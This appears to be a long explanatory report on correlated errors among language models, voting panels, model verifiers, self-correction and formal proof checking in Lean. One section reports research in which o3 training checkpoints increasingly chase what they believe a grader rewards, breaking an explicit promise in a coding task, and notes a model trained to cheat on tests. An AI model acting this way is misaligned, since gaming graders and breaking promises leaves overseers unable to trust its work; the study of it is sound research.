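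A high correlation between models' errors doesn't always show that they share biases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like one. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events occurred, two forecasters who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have errors that correlate at 0.75. The 0.77 figure therefore provides very little evidence about whether the models share biases.

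### Five rules for combining votes

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether a cleverer rule than majority voting could overcome shared errors. They drew 25 answers to each question from each of five open-weight models, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters, giving 125 votes per question. They asked 100 questions on general facts (BoolQ), 100 on common sense (Com2Sense), 100 on events that took place after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam. Every question had two possible answers.

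The researchers compared five rules:

- return the majority answer
- return the answer with the highest stated confidence
- weight each vote by its stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects its answer to be
- return the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the voters predicted

The last rule can select the right answer even when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of voters believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of all voters to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% actually choose it, so the rule rejects it.

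None of the five rules consistently did better than a single answer. On the forecasting questions, all of them did about as well as guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the surprisingly popular rule usually picked the wrong answer, and doing the opposite gave 80% accuracy. The models apparently included no well-informed minority that could predict the majority's mistake.

The exam, however, is an unusually harsh test because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. On its yes/no questions, the answer that models usually give is therefore likely to be wrong. The experiment was also too small to rule out modest gains, because with 100 questions the 95% interval typically extends eight to ten points on either side of the measured accuracy. On BoolQ, a majority vote over GPT-OSS-20B's own samples scored 80%, while its single answers averaged 74%.

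On a yes/no question, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so a right answer with 40% of the votes always loses, whereas it could win if the wrong votes were split among several answers. In this important respect, two-option questions are the least favorable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favorable. Their results are good evidence that polling open models can't settle hard yes/no questions, but weaker evidence about questions with many possible answers or about the strongest commercial models.

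In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one, although there was no right answer. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a score of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score allows for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain the result. Those models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Models can therefore agree for reasons other than shared knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how much these habits contribute to errors on real questions.

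### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that voting does not help.

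The 15 models averaged about 0.75, so the vote did nearly ten points better than a model picked at random would on average, and only four models beat it. Models that scored below 0.6 had the same vote as Gemini. The result is a strong argument against giving weak models an equal vote, but it doesn't show how a panel of the four best models would have done.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time, so the result is not clear evidence for Manrique and colleagues' inference that the models collectively know the answers. The five questions that every model missed are not clear evidence of shared ignorance either. One referred to a document the models had not seen, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine.

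### Where a second model helps

Two models can often give the same answer when both are wrong, yet disagree on most of the questions that one of them gets wrong. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong. A second model gets 70 of these right and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 18 of the other 30. The models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, but they disagree on 82 of the first model's 100 errors, and each disagreement could alert a user. The 60% figure can therefore be consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama3.1-70B repeated fewer than a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

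Disagreement was a useful warning even among Kohli's highly correlated judges. Their majority verdict was right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when they were not.

Panels also tend to beat their average member. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against about 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Verga and colleagues (2024) had found panels superior. Kohli explains the difference by noting that they compared panels with the average judge. Someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task may reasonably prefer a panel, because finding out takes labelled examples.

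Some panels do better than their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations judged labels for online shopping data. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Mixing models helps most when they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three samples from the best model. The mixed panels scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, and they scored higher in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been chance. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models, regardless of accuracy, the vote did worse than the trio's best member by an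 average of two points on easier questions and ten on harder ones.

Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because the model tended to miss in the same direction every time. Groups of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups of copies of one model. However, none of the 4,928 mixed groups tested was significantly better than a group of copies of the best model.

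Accuracy often matters more than diversity when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims, and if it is 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model accepted only 15% of false claims, both would accept 6.8%.

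Gorbett and colleagues found these two average correlations, for pairs within and between model families, using one method of reading judgments from the models' internal states. With that method, joint acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower between families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With a second method, it was slightly higher between families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

A panel can still improve if its designer measures redundancy directly. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker judges whose errors were less similar. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The accuracy gain is small, but the best panel evidently isn't always made up of the best individual judges.

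### What to measure before paying for a panel

A buyer can estimate most of a panel's value from a few hundred labelled questions like those the panel will handle. The questions should have the same format as the real ones, since Chen's GPQA results changed completely when the answer options were removed.

The co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, limits how much a vote or router can improve on the best model. Suppose the best model answers 264 of 300 questions correctly, or 88%, and every model is wrong on 24, or 8%. A vote or router could reach at most 92%, a gain of four points. Because of sampling error, the true co-failure rate could be as low as about 5%, which would allow a gain of up to seven points. If even seven points wouldn't justify the extra cost, the buyer doesn't need to investigate further. Chen notes that this test costs nothing extra for someone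 who already has graded answers from each model.

If the limit leaves enough room, the buyer should compare the panel's actual vote with the best single model. Choosing the best model on one half of the questions and making the comparison on the other is safer, because the highest score on any set is probably partly due to luck. The comparison should also account for cost, since the money spent on calling five models once each might instead buy five samples from the best model or longer reasoning.

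Someone who wants to use agreement to decide which answers to trust needs to know the accuracy of unanimous answers. If 200 of the 300 answers are unanimous and 18 of those are wrong, the error rate among them is 9%, whatever rate the theory of independent votes predicts. The number of questions decided by one vote is also useful, because Shu's results suggest that replacing one judge with a test helps only on those questions.

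A buyer without labelled questions can create some by altering true statements. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses corrupted factual claims to measure how often a panel's judges miss the same error, and checks high-risk approvals against evidence. A panel that misses many of these planted errors has clearly failed. One that catches them all may still miss the mistakes models make on their own, which may be harder to spot.

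## Can a model verifier catch what a model generator gets wrong?

Model verifiers catch many errors, but a verifier that is reliable on questions the generator usually answers correctly can be nearly useless on questions the generator usually gets wrong.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability p. A verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, its false-acceptance rate. Out of all samples, a share pt is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

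pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, at p = 0.3. At p = 0.02 it is 0.018/0.116, or 16%. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but at p = 0.02 there are 49 wrong answers for every right one, and the verifier accepts one in ten of the wrong ones.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right, p/(1 − p), by t/f, which is 9 in this example. Moshkov and colleagues' strict panel accepted 18.7% of right proofs and 1.1% of wrong ones, a ratio of 17. On a problem with p = 0.02, a proof that passed such a panel would be right only about 26% of the time. For accepted proofs to be right 90% of the time on that problem, a verifier with t = 0.9 could accept at most about one in 490 wrong proofs.

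The false-acceptance rate in the formula must be the rate for the question at hand, which may be far above the average. On Question B, 30% of samples are right and 60% share one wrong answer. A verifier that shares the generator's misconception might accept 90% of the right answers, 90% of the popular wrong ones and 10% of the rest. An accepted answer would then be right about 33% of the time, compared with 30% for an unchecked one.

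### Resampling until an answer passes

A system can keep drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. If each draw passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, independently of the others, the chance of returning a right answer within N draws is

(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the acceptance formula again, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one of N draws passes. More draws therefore make the system more likely to return an answer to a given question, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right.

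Over a mixed set of questions, accepted answers become less reliable. Suppose a generator has p = 0.3 on 500 questions and p = 0.02 on another 500, and the verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on all of them.

| Draws allowed per question | Accepted answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 144 | 84 | 63% |
| 4 | 600 | 352 | 248 | 59% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 475 | 525 | 47% |

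The early draws mostly settle the easier questions. Later draws go to the remaining questions, most of which are hard, and add many wrong answers to the accepted set. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the total is 60 after one draw, peaks at 104 with up to four draws, and ends at about −50.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much this limit holds back weaker models. The study used the tests supplied with two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. One task was to write a program that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed the original tests, because they contained only whole numbers.

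Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the larger set if a weaker model had written them. Some weaker models therefore couldn't match a single sample from GPT-4o, however many samples they generated. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of samples when a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. It was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation is free. As the number of samples grew, reliability fell steeply for some models and gradually for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

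*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the limit to plan how to divide a budget between generating answers and checking them. The method estimates p, t and f from a small set of labelled tasks. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible plan, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

Sometimes the best plan was to use no verifier. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an agent with one attempt per bug fixed 32.5%. Adding a model verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the system had nothing else to return. The planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. The measure counts a missing answer as a failure, so a user who prefers no fix to a wrong one might still want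 the verifier.

### When repeated verifier votes help

Repeating a check would help a lot if the verifier's mistakes were independent from one call to the next. If each call accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), a majority of three calls accepts 97.2% of right answers and 2.8% of wrong ones, which raises the ratio t/f from 9 to about 35. But a false-acceptance rate of 10% could also mean that the verifier always accepts the same tenth of wrong answers and always rejects the rest. In that case, a majority of repeated calls would still accept 10% of wrong answers.

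Taking a majority vote over several verifier calls can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose each call accepts a right answer 90% of the time and a typical wrong one 70% of the time. A majority of three independent calls accepts them 97.2% and 78.4% of the time, so the ratio of right to wrong acceptance rates falls from 1.29 to 1.24. Iyengar proves more generally that, on a given question, voting makes accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

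In the experiments, eight models judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B, and one call to a randomly chosen judge was compared with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the majority vote accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1% with one call, and 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. The accuracy of the returned answers barely changed. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, but only about 15% would have if the judges had erred independently at the same average rate.

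On GPQA, nine verifier calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, the accuracy of the returned answers rose by 4.8 percentage points. Repetition helps if most calls reject the typical wrong answer, which a developer can measure on labelled examples. The difficulty of the questions for the generator evidently doesn't determine whether it helps, since GPQA is the harder test.

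### Models that revise their own answers

In intrinsic self-correction, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it without outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this from revision guided by search results, program output, people or other models. Improvement with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can recognize its own mistakes.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning in this way and sometimes became less accurate. A little arithmetic shows how easily that can happen. If a model starts with accuracy p, fixes a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, its accuracy becomes

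p + (1 − p)c − pd

If 90% of a model's first answers are right (p = 0.9) and revision makes 2% of those wrong, it has to fix 18% of the initially wrong answers to keep overall accuracy the same. At the same 2% rate, that required percentage rises as first-draft accuracy improves.

This may be one reason self-correction adds little to strong models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports minimal gains for DeepSeek-V3 and suggests that such models already find and fix errors as they reason. The gains could also be small just because a model with a high starting score has fewer errors to fix.

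Better evidence comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which measures a "blind spot" where a model can correct an error in a user's text but not the same error in its own output. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. For other models, appending "Wait" to the faulty output removed most of the blind spot.

| Model without extended reasoning | Accuracy | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
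|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about the error, so these models must have been able to find it but usually didn't start checking. The paper attributes part of the reasoning models' advantage to training on text in which a correction follows an error.

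*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. Every model tested corrected some of the errors, in one case changing a 50% discount back to the 30% given in the problem. But all except DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. On MATH-500, two ordinary models recovered about as well as QwQ, an early reasoning model. QwQ's self-checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing.

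A planted error is probably easier for a model to notice than an error it makes repeatedly, because the planted error differs from what the model would have written. These experiments therefore show that models can repair slips in their own reasoning, but they are weak evidence about Question B and even weaker evidence about the misreading in Question C.

### How well models judge solutions and proofs

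Earlier experiments found that models grade steps in mathematics more accurately than they produce them. A verifier with that advantage can still accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a single call to one of Iyengar's judges accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8. By the acceptance formula, that judge's approval would raise the probability that an answer is right from 30% to only 44%.

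*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 204 competition proofs with human grades, few of which were correct, and on solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half of these solutions had the right final answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B under three prompts, before and after reinforcement learning on graded proofs. Each verdict was the majority of five judgments.

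| Prompt | Accepted proofs that were right | Right proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right final answer | Solutions with the right final answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18% | 99.9% | 58% | 75% |
| Intermediate | 23% | nearly 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Strict | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Intermediate, after training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Strict, after training | 50% | 96% | 66% | 23% |

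The 60% in the fourth column is a poor result, since accepting solutions at random would have given 50%. Under the intermediate prompt, the judge accepted 67% of solutions with the right final answer and about 44% of those with a wrong one. The low figures in the last column are harder to interpret, because a strict judge should reject a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, whereas a solution with a wrong final answer always contains an error.

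Training greatly improved the intermediate prompt's results on proofs, but switching to the strict prompt without training did about as well. On final answers, training made the judge far stricter but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to spot poor style, such as missing justifications, more than to assess the mathematics. Adding a grading rubric to the intermediate prompt helped far more than training did. With the rubric, 92% of the solutions the judge accepted had the right final answer, and it still accepted 77% of all solutions with right answers.

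They also show that a verification benchmark can be misleading. On an existing set of graded proofs, they tried a rule that marks a proof wrong if the problem contains the word "triangle", right if the text contains a line of three hyphens, and wrong otherwise. The rule was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier that used only a numerical summary of each text was correct 75% of the time, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4.

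Errors in the human grades also limit what that set can measure. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the grades 87.7% of the time, while the human graders' own accuracy was estimated at 90.4%. When a judge's agreement is this close to the graders' accuracy, a benchmark can no longer show whether another judge is better.

Two popular remedies were splitting a proof into steps to judge each separately, which brought no improvement, and averaging the scores of different judges, which generally failed to beat the best single judge. For choosing among several proofs, the most effective method combined individual scores with comparisons between pairs. Comparing every pair is more accurate than a knockout tournament, but for 16 proofs it takes 120 comparisons instead of 15.

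### A fresh context or a different model

Many loops give the verifier only the question and the answer, so that it doesn't start from the generator's reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* supports this practice, since it found that models corrected more errors when the text seemed to come from someone else. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator likewise approved its own proofs even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws in them. A fresh context can make a model more likely to look for errors, but it can't remove a misconception learned in training, because the same model is still doing the checking.

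A verifier from a different company may not share the misconception, but Gorbett and colleagues found small differences between same-family and mixed pairs, which is a reason not to count on it. A different verifier is worth having if it is accurate on the task and rejects the generator's typical errors, and which company made it is a poor guide to either.

Verifiers can also favor answers like their own because they make the same errors as the generator, even without a bias toward a familiar style. The graders in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did this.

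The fair test of whether a verifier favors its own answers compares how often it accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts another model's wrong answers, on questions of similar difficulty. A high approval rate for its own answers doesn't prove bias, because those answers may be better.

Even that comparison depends on how the cutoff is set. Iyengar found that for 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed cutoff more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. This happened because the scoring models gave the larger model's answers higher scores overall. When each generator had its own cutoff, set so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only nine of the 19 scoring models.

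Tests that only pass or fail a program have no cutoff to adjust. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the old model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models are less reliable, because they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. A strong model can have a larger share of its wrong programs pass and still do better on that measure, because it writes fewer wrong programs. If it is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of its passing programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%. Both figures assume that every right program passes. A developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

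### Judging research proposals

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers use expert opinion as the reference. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Under a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B approved every proposal that experts considered sound and 94.6% of those they considered unsound. A stricter prompt lowered these rates to 74.4% and 44.4%, which raised their ratio, t/f, from 1.06 to 1.68. The model therefore had some ability to judge proposals but barely used it under the standard prompt.

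*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only preferences that rest on a difference of at least two points and that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

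The best model, Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure from the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement with the experts' preference was 83% on the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals. The human lead is therefore fairly clear. But with only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing.

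Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but it apparently got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question put too much weight on how directly each one answers it. If so, better instructions might close part of the gap.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the reader's rough estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The criticism is fair if the test is meant to measure what models could do at their best. But general ability doesn't guarantee a better score under the existing conditions. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the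 leading models on general tests of AI agents, performed near chance.

The result doesn't extend to all judgments about research. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares judgments with measured experimental results, the best model beat the expert baseline. Models may be worse at judging proposals in general, or they may only differ from safety researchers about what makes a proposal good. Expert agreement can't show which is true, because the experts may also be wrong about which projects would succeed.

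### Verdicts as training rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, and the verifier's verdict can supply one when there is no answer key. An error in the verdict then affects the model's later answers as well as the one being judged, because the model is trained on that reward.

The simplest such reward is a majority vote, in which a sample earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose one round of training doubles the weight of the rewarded answer relative to the others. On Question A, the right answer's share rises from 40% to 57%. On Question B, the popular wrong answer rises from 60% to 75% and the right one falls from 30% to 19%. On Question C, the misreading rises from 95% to 97%. Agreement rises on all three questions, so it isn't evidence that the training is working. Average accuracy can still improve if questions like A are common, or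 if skills learned on them carry over to the others.

A model grader gives right answers an average reward of t and wrong answers an average of f. If the share of samples that are right is p = 0.02, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then 84% of the rewarded samples are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues warn about this problem in a related method, which trains a model to imitate samples that passed a verifier. Reinforcement learning is less affected because it compares rewards, and a right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. But if the grader accepts 90% of right answers and always accepts one kind of wrong answer, training will favor that kind of wrong answer, however low the average false-acceptance rate is.

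A model can also come to base its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run. A model that tries to do the task and one that tries to satisfy the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences.

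Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For an earlier version of o3, the copy with the task-rewarding grader broke the promise 40% of the time and the other copy 24%. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

A second experiment used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 evaluations. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the style that the documents attributed to the grader when it conflicted with what users or developers preferred. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' behavior changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that the training increased sensitivity to the grader specifically,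 rather than to instructions or documents in general. The trend varied between evaluations.

These versions came from a run that aimed only at capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The result also concerns deliberate choices more than honest mistakes. For a generator-verifier loop, it matters mainly for measuring the verifier's errors. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive to the grader after training that rewarded cheating on tests. The average shift in its behavior rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A grader's false-acceptance rate on answers written before training may therefore greatly understate its rate on answers written afterwards. To find out, a developer needs fresh labelled examples or a check that played no part in training.

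## What does a formal proof or a test settle that a model's approval does not?

Research mathematics is a good place to compare a model's approval with stronger evidence, because mathematicians have checked AI-written proofs with model verifiers, expert referees and proof-checking programs. A formal proof settles whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but not whether the formal statement correctly expresses the claim someone wanted to prove.

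### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Most of the recent AI results use one called Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even, we start from the definition of even, which gives m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b. The proof must give a number c for which m + n = 2c and justify each step by a rule. Here c = a + b works, because the distributive law gives 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A proof that used c = ab would fail however well it read, because no rule turns 2a + 2b into 2ab.

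People and models write long proofs using tactics, which are programs that search for the steps at this level of detail and fill them in. A small program called the kernel checks the completed proof against Lean's basic rules, so a faulty tactic can't get a false result accepted. The user has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the model that chose them. A shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems that have already passed this check.

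A careless or dishonest submission can still look finished when it isn't. It might contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, assume the conclusion as a new axiom, or redefine a term so that the claim becomes trivial. A checker called Comparator guards against this by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement. It accepts the submission only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a fresh check by the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists what a user still has to trust: the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs.

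Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, that a proof checker's acceptance establishes only that the exact proof works in the exact environment where it was checked. The formal statement may still not match the intended theorem, and the theorem may be neither new nor important.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

These distinctions mattered in Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems. Mathematicians graded the 212 answers that Aletheia's own verifier had passed, and the table groups those answers by grade.

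| Grade | Answers | Could a formal check have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | Yes, the argument would not pass |
| Valid, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 | No |
| Correct as intended | 13 | Nothing to catch |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 | No, there was no precise statement to check |

A proof checker's kernel would have separated the 137 flawed arguments from the 63 valid ones, but it could not have divided the valid ones into the groups of 50 and 13.

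In practice the separation would have been less clean. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny part of the research literature has been formalized in Lean, so some of the 63 valid arguments would probably have failed because they relied on published theorems that aren't there. The human grades are imperfect too. Most of the mathematicians in the first round of grading were not specialists in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to cut the pool to 27 candidates for the experts. Nobody graded the other 488 problems, so the study doesn't show how many right answers the verifier rejected.

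Problem 75 involved an error in the problem statement and another in the proof. The problem concerns infinite networks that need uncountably many colors if linked points must have different colors. In 1995 Erdős suggested a stronger version but left out a condition on how many points the network may have, and Aletheia solved that version with a network larger than he had intended. Its argument also contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by adding an assumption, the continuum hypothesis. A proof assistant would have rejected the invalid step, but it would have accepted the repaired proof even though that proof doesn't address the problem Erdős intended.

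The 13 intended solutions also had to be checked for novelty. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature, and three were rediscoveries of published results. Of the remaining five problems, the agent was apparently the first to solve two fully and three in part. The count of new solutions was once nine. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than anything else, and formal checking can't help with either.

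### A vague problem with two formal proofs

The question in Erdős Problem 728 is how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. (The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) Read literally, the question is trivial, because if a = n, both expressions equal n! × b! and the gap is b, which can be as large as we like. Erdős must have meant to exclude such cases, but the wording on the problem website wasn't clear about how.

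*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a formal proof that was sound but settled only one reading of the problem. Kevin Barreto announced the Lean proof on 4 January 2026. Harmonic's Aristotle system had produced it from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the website's forum agreed to count it as a partial result and agreed on what the full problem should be. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof of it. The accepted theorem requires a and b to stay below a fixed fraction of n and shows that the gap can still grow like the logarithm of n.

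Lean accepted both proofs. Their standing differs only because people read the two statements and compared them with what Erdős probably intended.

### Errors in formal statements

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. Contributors have fixed 291 of them that didn't express the intended mathematics. At least 83% of the errors arose in translation, while others came from the original text or from conventions it left unstated. Translation errors are easy to make because Lean has its own conventions. For natural numbers, for example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied symbol by symbol can change its meaning.

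An audit of 100 formal statements from one release found at least 14 that did not faithfully express the original problems. Seven differed slightly but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a system might get credit for proving too little. That is a low rate of dangerous errors, but people had already reviewed these statements. A statement that a model writes for its own proof may be more prone to such errors.

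Reviewers can test a new definition by proving small facts about it, for example that a definition of "prime" includes 7 and excludes 1. The maintainers also run automated provers on the whole collection, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof usually means that the statement is wrong. These methods catch many mistakes, but somebody still has to check that each statement matches its intended meaning.

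### What expert referees add

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 test of four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 specialists refereed the systems' 39 ordinary written proofs under code names, with two or three referees for each proof. A proof passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without a second review.

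For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed. ProofCouncil, which mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro but also consulted models from Google and Anthropic, produced passing proofs for six. One of its other proofs needed major revisions, the editors rejected two, and a technical failure left one problem without an answer. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own produced passing proofs for five of the ten problems, and for four of the nine that ProofCouncil answered. ProofCouncil cost $3,186, and GPT-5.5 Pro on its own cost $117.

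One of ProofCouncil's extra successes was on a problem about a randomly driven equation, where the single model failed. ProofCouncil found a new argument that all three referees rated essentially flawless. But it made only limited use of the other companies' models and spent about 27 times as much, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing models caused the extra successes. The council's internal checks also didn't make its output safe to accept. One of the rejected proofs relied on a supposed fact from the literature, supported by one citation that covered only a special case and another that was irrelevant.

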